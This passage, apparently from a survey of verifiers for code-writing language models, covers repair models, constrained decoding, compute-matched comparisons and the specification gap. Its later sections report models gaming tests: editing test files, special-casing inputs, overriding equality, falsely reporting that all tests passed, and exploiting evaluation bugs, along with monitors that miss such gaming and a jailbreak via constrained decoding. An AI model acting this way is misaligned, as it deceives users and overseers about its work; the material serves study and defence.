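reward = (1 − v) × valid + v × similarity

Here "valid" is 1 or 0, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and v is the share of programs in the current batch that pass the validator. The reward depends mostly on validity early in training, when few programs pass, and mostly on similarity once most of them do.

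The table shows the percentage of Ansible programs that passed the validator. In the third column, the original model tried to correct its own errors using the same messages.

| Model that wrote the program | No repair | Own repair | Trained repair model | Original model fine-tuned on Ansible, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.6 | 20.1 | 94.3 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.0 | 21.3 | 92.8 | 52.4 |
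| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59.4 | 60.7 | 97.8 | 71.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 55.4 | 57.7 | 95.6 | 89.6 |

The untrained models barely used the error messages, much like the weaker models in the ABAP study. The trained model did use them, although it was no larger than the smallest untrained model. There was less to gain for Bash and SQL, because most of the models already wrote valid code more than 95% of the time.

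Validity was easier to improve than content. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the average similarity to the reference rose only from 0.31 to 0.40. Fu and colleagues did not run the Ansible programs. In a check on SQL queries, their similarity measure agreed with the actual results about 76% of the time.

They also trained repair models with each half of the reward alone, using programs written by the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen. With only the validator's verdict as the reward, 99.0% of programs passed, but similarity fell from 0.35 to 0.21. Rewarding only similarity raised it to 0.40, but the pass rate dropped to 22.5%. When they used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write Ansible from scratch, only 48.8% of its programs passed. Correcting a program seems to be easier than writing one for a model of this size.

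### Habits and guarantees

Training on verdicts changes what a model tends to write, but any new output can still be wrong. Even after repair, between 2% and 7% of the Ansible programs in the table failed the validator. Leang and colleagues had their trained provers write one proof each for a large set of new statements. When they ran Lean on 2,000 of these proofs, 12.2% failed.

If Lean accepts a proof at run time, the statement holds, however the model was trained. But the check cannot make a weak model produce a valid proof. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average, so training that raises p from 2% to 20% cuts the average from 50 attempts to five.

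Training on a verifier's verdicts can improve a model on tasks that the verifier never checked. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, models trained with verifiers for Dafny and Python also improved at writing verified Rust. A checker's guarantee, however, covers only the property it tested in that particular output.

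## Do small models with verifiers match larger ones?

Several of the small models described so far beat a much larger model when they had a verifier, but in most of these comparisons the larger model had none. Anyone who can run a compiler on a small model's code can usually run it on a large model's code too.

### A test with four arms

A fair test has four conditions: the small model alone, the small model with the verifier, the large model alone, and the large model with the verifier. Papers often emphasise the comparison between the small model with the verifier and the large model alone. This comparison helps a user who has only those two options, for example because the large model is a paid service that doesn't support constrained decoding. It doesn't show that the verifier makes up for the small model's size, because the verifier might help the large model just as much.

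Mündler and colleagues' type constraints prevented compilation errors in far more of Gemma 2 2B's programs than Gemma 2 27B's, but a much smaller share of the small model's corrected programs passed the tests. The small model's pass rate therefore rose by 1.5 percentage points and the large model's by 1.7, so the gap between them hardly changed.

### Turning an API's documentation into constraints

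*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested constraints on an unusually wide range of models. A web API lets one program request data or actions from another over the internet. Each call names an endpoint, which combines a web address with a method such as GET or POST, and usually adds parameters. In one task, the model had to save a project in the planning tool Asana as a template with a given name.

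Many providers describe their APIs in OpenAPI, a machine-readable format. Maninger and colleagues wrote software that translates these descriptions into text patterns for constrained decoding:

1. Once the model has written the method, the decoder allows only addresses that accept it.
2. Once the address is complete, the decoder allows only that endpoint's parameters, each at most once.
3. After a parameter's name, it allows only values of the right type.
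4. The model cannot close the list until it has supplied every required parameter.

The main test had 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four APIs. The models wrote JavaScript and had one attempt per task. In one version they wrote the whole call, and in the other they received the correct endpoint and filled in the arguments. The table shows the percentage of calls that matched the expected request.

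| Model | Whole call, no constraint | Whole call, constrained | Arguments, no constraint | Arguments, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0 | 7 | 17 | 39 |
| StarCoder 1B | 3 | 19 | 22 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 0 | 10 | 24 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 14 | 42 | 29 | 59 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 10 | 36 | 19 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 17 | 46 | 26 | 66 |
| Code Llama 70B | 30 | 50 | 42 | 72 |
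| GPT-4o | 58 | – | 59 | – |

All 23 models that ran with the constraint improved on both versions of this test. With arguments, seven of the 14 small models beat GPT-4o's 59%, as did the larger Code Llama 70B, which scored 72%. On whole calls, no constrained model reached GPT-4o's 58%, and the best small one scored 42%.

The results differ because the constraint rules out endpoints that don't exist but doesn't identify which real one the user needs. Code Llama 70B chose the right endpoint in 59% of tasks without the constraint and 57% with it, while GPT-4o did so in 73%. GPT-4o's advantage disappears when the prompt supplies the endpoint.

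GPT-4o was not tested with constraints because OpenAI doesn't give users the control over decoding that the method requires. In 31% of its argument completions, GPT-4o used a parameter that the API doesn't have. A program could detect all of these errors in the finished call and have the model try again, but Maninger and colleagues did not test this. Adding the relevant documentation to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on whole calls to 66%. The best small model with both documentation and constraints, StarCoder2 3B, scored 54%.

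Results for all four arms are available for the open models. On calls with arguments, the constrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen beat the unconstrained Code Llama 70B by 23 points but trailed the constrained one by 7. An awkward setup inflates some of the gains on whole calls. Without the constraint, most of the Qwen models and both Llama 3.1 models, including the 70-billion-parameter one, scored zero because they could not continue the given line of code in valid syntax.

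The gains were smaller in a second test, which used 28 tasks from real GitHub projects. On whole calls, the average score rose from 40% to 50%, but six of the 23 models got worse. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 39% (11 tasks) to 7% (two tasks), probably because more of its code failed to run, though it improved in every other setting. Code Llama 70B fell from 71% to 61%. StarCoder2 3B scored 64% with or without the constraint, the same as GPT-4o. Maninger and colleagues suggest that these tasks were easier because the models had seen many similar calls in training.

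The constraint also slowed a StarCoder2 model from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although faster engines could avoid most of this slowdown.

### Equal attempts, equal compute and equal time

The four arms also need the same budget, because a small model can often make several attempts with the resources a large model uses for one. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) compared Code Llama models under three budgets in *The Larger the Better?*. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter model took about 10 times as much computation as one from the 7-billion-parameter model, and 14 times as long on the same hardware.

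With an equal number of attempts, the larger models solved more tasks. With equal computation or equal time, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did up to 15% better on HumanEval and MBPP. On APPS, which is harder, the 7-billion-parameter model kept up only at small budgets, while the 13-billion-parameter model did best at almost every budget. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), another early study, also reports that the result depended on the task. With equal computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama solved more mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was almost always more cost-effective on competition programming.

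Hassid and colleagues counted a task as solved if any attempt passed all the tests, which assumes the user has the tests used for scoring. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, used some tests to select a program and others to score it. They compared eight attempts from smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models with one attempt from the 32-billion-parameter version. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

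| Benchmark | 3B, eight attempts | 7B, eight attempts | 14B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed of 7B relative to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 2.0 times |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 27.1 | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 56.6 | 1.3 times |

The 7-billion-parameter model was faster even with eight attempts because a graphics card can write several texts at once. To produce one token for each of B texts, it must read the model's weights from memory and do the calculations. Whichever takes longer sets the time:

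time per step ≈ max(bP/β, 2BP/F)

P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, β the bytes the card can read per second, and F the calculations it can do per second. Only the second term grows with B. At two bytes per parameter, the terms are equal when B = F/β, which is about 295 on Nvidia's H100. Below that, adding texts adds no time in this simplified model. In practice, eight attempts on MBPP+ took the 7-billion-parameter model 1.73 times as long as one. The advantage is greatest for a single user, because a busy server already fills the card with other users' requests.

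Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes find a correct program. On BigCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model trailed the 32-billion-parameter one by 8.7 points on a single attempt, but by only 1.4 points in the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, the gap after 50 attempts was still 5.7 points.

The comparison does not include the 32-billion-parameter model with eight attempts. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on all four benchmarks when both had eight attempts, so the 32-billion-parameter model would probably have beaten it too, though it would have taken longer.

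Galanti and colleagues ran all four arms in an experiment on compression. They stored each weight of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in about one bit instead of 16. This cut the weights from 55 GB to 3.8 GB, about the size of a 2-billion-parameter model at normal precision.

| Benchmark | Compressed, one attempt | Original, one attempt | Compressed, eight attempts | Original, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
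| HumanEval+ | 85.5 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| MBPP+ | 68.9 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.6 | 16.8 | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 19.2 | 26.7 | 51.5 | 53.9 |

In this experiment, the tests narrowed the gap to 2.5 points or less on every benchmark. When memory is limited, a compressed large model may therefore be a better choice than a small one, although the two experiments used different model families and didn't compare these options directly.

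All of these results depend on good tests. When a compressed 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own tests, it came within 1.1 to 3.9 points of a single answer from the 32-billion-parameter model after eight attempts. On BigCodeBench, it reached 53.5% after 50 attempts with its own tests and 67.9% with the benchmark's tests. Many of its tests gave the same result for correct and incorrect programs.

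### Several answers from a 7B model against one from a 32B model

Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, ran an equal-time test without a verifier. The models had to complete code that depends on other files in the same project. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder wrote one answer in the time the 7-billion-parameter version wrote seven in Python or six in C#. From those seven or six, the system kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

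Chiarotto and colleagues scored the answers by their similarity to the original code, with a maximum score of 1. Over ten groups of 150 tasks, the smaller model scored about 0.04 higher in Python, a statistically significant difference, but the difference in C# was not significant. The smaller model ran on one graphics card and the larger on four.

This is weak evidence about working code because a program can closely resemble the original and still fail. Hassid and colleagues, who did run tests, found that selecting a small model's answer by probability was worse than taking a single answer from a larger model with the same amount of compute. They generated the larger model's answer by choosing its most probable token at every step.

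In a separate experiment, Chiarotto and colleagues gave error messages to five models on HumanEval. Four had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth had 80 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. Each model wrote a function with tests based on the examples in the prompt, ran the code, and revised it if there was an error. Most models gained 3 to 4 points, and CodeGemma 7B gained 10. The gain did not depend on a model's initial score, so the feedback did little to help weaker models catch up. When one small model wrote the code and another revised it, three rounds of revision were no better than one.

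### Comparisons on other tasks

The table collects results from earlier sections, as percentages. In the rows from Loula and colleagues, "alone" means with a grammar mask but without the additional check.

| Study and task | Verifier | Sizes | Small alone | Small with verifier | Large alone | Large with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, Java that compiles | Static analysis | 1.1B, 175B | 60.0 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 74.3 |
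| Biagiola and colleagues, TOML that matches the reference | Complete grammar | 2B, 32B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Loula and colleagues, planning goals | Simulated plan | 1B, 8B | 4.6 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 41.9 |
| Loula and colleagues, SQL queries | Column check | 1B, 8B | 25.0 | 34.8 | 55.9 | 62.0 |
| Mündler and colleagues, TypeScript that passes tests | Type checker | 2B, 9B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
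| Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, Rust with changed libraries | Compiler messages | 9B, Claude Opus 4.8 (size not public) | 10.0 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 85.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, C to Rust that compiles | Compiler messages | 4B, 30B | – | 85 | – | 97 |
| Lin and colleagues, competition proofs | Lean, 32 attempts | 8B, 671B | – | 84.6 | – | 82.4 |

In four of the six complete rows, the small model with a verifier beat the large model alone. When both had the verifier, the large model won in every row except TOML, where a correct answer requires little beyond the right syntax. The small prover also beat a larger one with the same checker, but it had learned partly from the larger one's proofs, so its lead is better evidence about training than about verification. Reddy and colleagues' results on drafting don't fit the table because every model they compared had the same kind of mask.

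Verifiers narrowed the gap between small and larger models for Java and reversed it for TOML, but widened it for planning goals and Rust. This may be because some verifiers leave more work to the model than others. Static analysis lists the valid names and a grammar excludes every invalid symbol, so even a weak model benefits. A compiler message or a failed simulation only shows that something is wrong, and the model still has to find a correct alternative.

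### Where the gains are large

Verifiers help most when a model fails mainly by producing invalid output and the full rules are available. This is true of strict formats such as TOML, and of web APIs and Java projects, where software can look up every valid name.

Rare languages also leave a lot of room for improvement because models have been trained on little code in them. For example, the repair model of Fu and colleagues helped far more in Ansible than in Bash or SQL. But gains in rare languages aren't always large. The Qwen models made little use of compiler messages in ABAP.

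Gains are smaller in common languages, where most remaining mistakes are in what the program does. They also tend to shrink as programs get longer, because each additional line can contain an error the verifier doesn't detect. For example, Weiss and colleagues' repair loop failed on most of the longer C files.

The model's missing knowledge is a firmer limit on what verifiers can do. A constraint cannot identify which endpoint the user needs, and tests cannot select a correct program if the model never writes one. When Galanti and colleagues increased the number of attempts to 500, 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks still had no correct program.

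### Do the gains fade as models improve?

Gains from syntax checking shrink quickly as models get larger. In the TOML test, the complete grammar helped the 2-billion-parameter model a great deal but did not help the 80-billion-parameter model.

Vague feedback can even lower a strong model's performance. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) tested models on editing TikZ, a language for drawing figures. A message saying only that the requested change was missing helped the weaker model, a Qwen model, but made the stronger one, Gemini, perform worse. More detailed feedback gave Gemini modest gains. This feedback came from other AI models that looked at the picture or the code, so it was less reliable than feedback from a compiler.

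Other gains have not shrunk in larger models. In the web API study, Maninger and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much the constraint helped. In the Rust test with recently changed libraries, Claude Opus 4.8 gained slightly more from compiler messages than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen did. A better model may not know about changes made after its training ended, but it can often work out the correction from an error message.

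Strong models also have room to improve on more demanding checks. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) gave four large models the same proof tool and the same number of repairs on 164 C programming tasks. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed the tool's proof check on 75.6% of the tasks.

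## Programs that pass the check and are still wrong

A verifier checks a program against fixed rules, which may not match what the user wants. This mismatch is called the specification gap, and it exists for every kind of verifier, from parsers to proof checkers.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list called `nums`. Each program below passes a check and is still wrong.

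| Check | Program | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | `return max(numbers)` | There is no variable called `numbers` |
| Types | `return min(nums)` | It returns the smallest number |
| Tests that use only positive numbers | Start with `largest = 0` and replace it with any larger number in the list | It returns 0 if the list contains only −5 and −2 |
| Proof that no element is larger than the result | `return max(nums) + 1` | The result is never the largest number |

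The last row also applies to the Dafny method `Max` shown earlier. Its `ensures` line requires only that no element of the array is larger than `m`. If a programmer adds `m := m + 1;` after the loop, the proof still succeeds, although the method now always returns a wrong answer. The specification needs another line, which requires `m` to be one of the elements:

```dafny
ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
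```

Ordinary tests catch many errors that grammars and types miss, such as the `isNaN` call in the palindrome program. Gaps in the tests are harder to notice. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list, but the original tests contain only whole numbers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that passed these tests even though it turned decimals into whole numbers.

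Valid output can also be harmful. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that forcing a format can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Why retrying has a limit

Suppose a share p of a model's programs is right. The verifier accepts all of these and a share f of the wrong ones. Of all the programs the model writes, a share p is then right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted program is right is therefore

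p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 0.1, the chance that an accepted program is right is 53% for a model with p = 0.1 and 94% for one with p = 0.6. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is right by 1/f, which is 10 here, so the weaker model's odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9 and the stronger model's from 3:2 to 15:1.

More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts a program, but not the chance that an accepted program is right. The table shows the outcomes, in percent, if each model keeps trying until the verifier accepts a program or the attempts run out.

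| Model | Attempts | Right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 81 |
| p = 0.1 | 5 | 34 | 31 | 35 |
| p = 0.1 | 20 | 52 | 47 | 1 |
| p = 0.1 | Unlimited | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| p = 0.6 | 1 | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| p = 0.6 | 5 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| p = 0.6 | Unlimited | 94 | 6 | 0 |

Even with unlimited attempts, the weaker model is right less often than the stronger model is on a single attempt. But a model with p = 0.13 would match that single attempt, so the limit is consistent with results like those of Galanti and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts usually beat one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model. The limit matters more when the stronger model also has the verifier. To match the 94% that the stronger model then reaches, the weaker model would need tests that accept only one in 135 wrong programs instead of one in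 ten.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that p and f are the same for every attempt, and that the verifier accepts every correct program. If it accepts only a fraction t of correct programs, f/t replaces f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general formula that also covers mixtures of models.

In practice, p varies a lot between tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Iyengar's data solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. Given ten attempts at each problem, it solved 61% of them at least once, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Retries therefore go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

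The share f also varies between models. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Since the check helps the weaker model more, using the same f for both models exaggerates the gap between them.

To measure the combined effect, Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, used the original tests as the verifier, and ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. The original tests rejected a larger share of the weaker models' wrong programs, but those models wrote so many more of them that their accepted programs were still wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model could not match a single answer from GPT-4o, however many attempts it made. Most of the effect came from tasks with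 poor tests.

Suppose a correct program has a value of 1 and a wrong one that the user accepts has a value of −c. Using an accepted program is then worthwhile on average only if the probability that it is correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the experiment, even with no penalty for making more attempts. If c is large enough, the best number is zero.

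### Programs written to fit the tests

The value of f rises if a model writes programs to satisfy the tests instead of the request. Researchers call this behavior gaming the tests, or reward hacking.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures false acceptances with tasks that no correct program can pass. It takes existing coding tasks and changes their tests to contradict the description. In one version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 3 where the answer is 2. In the other, an added test contradicts an existing one. Every program that passes is therefore a false acceptance.

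The instructions told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests, despite an instruction not to.
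- They checked for the test's exact input and returned the expected value.
- They counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer on a later call.
- They changed how values compare, so that a result counted as equal to whatever the test expected.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models on 20 small Python tasks. In one task, the function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one of the five tests wrongly expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts under different prompts.

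| Model | Attempts that gamed the tests | Of these, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

These rates depend partly on unclear instructions. The prompt told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Because one test was faulty, a model could not do both. Kimi usually fitted its code to the faulty test, explained why, and asked for a correction, which is much less harmful than doing so silently. Gemini typically returned the expected value for the faulty test and reported that all tests had passed. In 97% of the attempts that gamed the tests, the model had identified the conflict in its written reasoning, so few of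 them were simple misunderstandings.

None of the models in the table is small. The evidence on small models comes mainly from training.

### Gaming during training

A model that learns from a verifier's verdicts gets the same reward for gaming a test as for writing a correct program, so training can make gaming more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased such gaming. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, began to game tests during training on code. Instructions not to game the tests delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it.

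Penalties can reduce gaming if the developer can detect it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's gaming rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, although the training used a different task. Filtering gamed examples out of the initial fine-tuning data also kept the rate low during training, without reducing the model's real performance.

Alibaba's Qwen team describes a larger effort in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team trained a model to fix bugs in real software projects. It had already deleted later versions of the code, which might contain the solution, and switched off internet access where the task did not require it. Some attempts still found shortcuts. Those that retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team therefore added a monitor:

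1. The system records every command, file edit and network request.
2. The monitor compares the record with a list of known shortcuts, such as opening the original correction on GitHub.
3. If it finds a match, the attempt gets a lower reward.
4. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer examines recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds them to the list.

On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks the model passed using a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, the same monitor set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate success.

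### What reduces gaming after training

Users who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions. The table shows how often, in percent, models passed tasks with contradictory tests in experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions | o3, short problems | over 85 | 33 |
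| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66 | 54 |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop and call a human | GPT-5, software projects | 54 | 9 |
| Option to stop and call a human | o3, software projects | 49 | 12 |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling the models to give the specification priority over the tests, leave a contradictory test failing, and report the conflict. None of the seven models gamed the tests in the 280 attempts with this sentence.

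Other tests found smaller effects. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a prompt against gaming reduced the model's rate of gaming on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57% of the final solutions as gamed. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced that rate by only six percentage points. Instructions may work best when they settle a conflict between the request and the tests. The BAITBENCH tasks had no such conflict and only offered an easier way to get a good score.

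Checking for gaming afterwards is unreliable when the code is complicated. In the ImpossibleBench study, AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of gamed solutions to short problems but only 42 to 65% of those in software projects. One monitor accepted a solution because the model had described the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility".

### Faulty specifications

Tests, including those that models write, can also be wrong by accident. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to change the tests for ImpossibleBench. To confirm that a changed task was impossible, they checked that both the original solution and an empty one failed it, but both also fail if the test file does not run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of the 348 software tasks with one changed result and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the changes had broken the test files. These broken files probably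 lowered the gaming rates that Zhong and colleagues reported, since a model cannot pass a test that does not run unless it repairs the file.

When a model writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. If it takes "largest" to mean "furthest from zero", its program may return −9 for the list [−9, 4] and its test may expect −9, so the wrong program passes. Galanti and colleagues found that weak tests were also a problem when their models wrote their own.

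Deriving the specification from existing code does not solve this. *Re:Form* rewards a model when its specification agrees with the code, so if the code has a bug, the specification may describe the bug.

Human-written tests have similar faults. The Qwen team built its training tasks from real corrections on GitHub, and some tests checked something unrelated to the task description or expected output containing a typo. Such tests reject good programs, and tasks the model never solved were far more likely to have unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. The team used existing Qwen models to judge the tasks and filter out faulty ones, and training on the rest improved results on two of three benchmarks. The judge was better at spotting unclear descriptions than tests that did not match the description.

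### Bugs in the checker

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as never accepting a wrong proof, in which case every accepted proof is right, however weak the model. A bug in the checker means that it accepts a small fraction of wrong proofs, which matters most when a weak model makes many attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 is right and the checker accepts one in 10,000 of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted proofs are wrong.

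Bhat and colleagues found such a bug in a published algorithm for grammar constraints, and AI systems have found others in Lean's kernel. Adding a second, independent checker is a good defence. If two checkers with unrelated bugs each accept one wrong proof in 10,000, both accept only one in 100 million. But both check the same statement, so if it allows a wrong program such as `max(nums) + 1`, the second checker will accept it too.

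Another weakness of test suites is that they usually run in the same environment as the program they judge. In one ImpossibleBench task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a class whose values count as equal to any string, and the test passed. It is safer to run the program separately and compare its output as plain data, much as Lean's comparator tool does with proofs. Restoring the original test files before scoring undoes any edits to them.

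Weaknesses in the test environment can make a measurement almost useless. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports on an evaluation by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of the task length the model could handle ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted these attempts.

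### Making the check stricter

Better tests reduce f. In the example with p = 0.1, lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the probability that an accepted program is right from 53% to 92%. A user can estimate f by running the tests on programs known to be wrong. Iyengar recommends measuring a verifier's error rates on a small labelled sample, and again whenever the model changes, because the same tests may accept more of a stronger model's mistakes.

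Hidden tests make it harder for models to tailor code to particular inputs. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the share of impossible tasks that models passed fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on ordinary tasks and stopped models from changing the tests, but models could still recognise the test inputs.

A compromise is to show the model some tests and keep others hidden for the final decision. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of repair by small code models, counts a repair as successful only if it passes both sets. The hidden tests have to stay out of the repair loop. If the model retries until a program passes them, they become part of the verifier, and the limit on retrying applies to them too.

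For proofs, a person can review the specification and leave the proof to the checker. This saves the most work when the specification is short. For example, experts only had to vet the statement of Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions it relies on. The specification of `Max` is only two lines long, yet a reader could easily miss that it never requires the result to be in the array. It helps to test the specification with a deliberately wrong program, such as the version that adds one. If the verifier accepts it, the specification is too weak.

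Many ordinary programs have no short specification. Describing everything an accounting system must do may take as much work as writing the system, and the description can contain just as many mistakes.

### Tasks without a mechanical verifier

No fixed rule can decide whether a web page looks good or an explanation is clear. Developers often use another language model to judge these qualities, but its errors are harder to control than a compiler's.

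The Qwen team tested a judge that rated web pages by looking at their code and screenshots. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. When the team used judges of this kind for training, the model learned to write longer and longer code because that raised its score. A judge that also clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem and led to better results.

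Asking several judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight AI judges on mathematics problems with known answers. A single judge accepted 51% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones, so its approval less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. A majority vote of nine judgements was no better, accepting 53% and 96%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of science questions, however, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

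Users know best what they wanted, but they usually don't give a clear verdict. In the Qwen team's records of engineers working with a coding assistant, 20% of follow-up messages expressed disapproval and 3.5% approval. The other 76.6% were neutral, often because the user moved on to the next request.

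## Activation steering on the same tasks, compared as a means of control

Activation steering needs only contrasting examples of a behaviour, so it can be used for goals that no parser or compiler can check. Researchers have also tried it on code and JSON, where it is a direct alternative to verifiers.

### Building and applying a steering vector

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used standard steering vectors, the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, to make models prefer one programming language or library over another. For Python and C++, they computed a vector for every layer from the last few tokens of each prompt, tried each vector on neutral prompts, and kept the layer that produced the most Python. When the model handled a new prompt, they added α times that layer's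 vector to the activations of every token.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. If the Python prompts average (3, 1) and the C++ prompts average (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0). With α = 1.5, the software adds (3, 0) to the state of every token. Real layers have thousands of numbers per token, and the vector captures every difference between the two sets of prompts. If the Python prompts are also shorter, some of that difference ends up in the vector.

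### Why a constant push cannot count brackets

To close brackets correctly, a model has to track how many are open. A steering vector can't supply this count, because the vector is the same after "x" as after "((x".

The effect is easiest to calculate if the vector enters just before the model computes its scores. Leaving aside a rescaling step that many models apply there, each token's score then changes by a fixed amount. Steering therefore multiplies the odds between any two tokens by the same factor at every position. Suppose the factor is 4 in favour of ")" over the end token, and the model was right 80% of the time before steering:

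| Text so far | Correct token | Odds of ")" against the end token | Errors | Odds after steering | Errors after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x | ")" | 4 to 1 | 20% | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| (x) | End token | 1 to 4 | 20% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The push helps where a bracket is missing and does harm where none is. Pushing the other way would reverse the two rows.

The argument is weaker for vectors added at earlier layers, as they usually are. Later layers process the altered state together with everything else the model has computed, so the same vector can have different effects in different places. If a model already tracks its open brackets, a vector might make it use that information more reliably.

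The argument also doesn't apply to conditional steering, in which software checks the current state to decide whether to add a steering vector and in which direction. For example, a parser could count the open brackets and select a suitable vector at each step. But a decoder with access to a parser could mask the invalid tokens instead. Masking is also stricter, because steering with any finite vector leaves every token with some probability.

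### Languages, libraries and types

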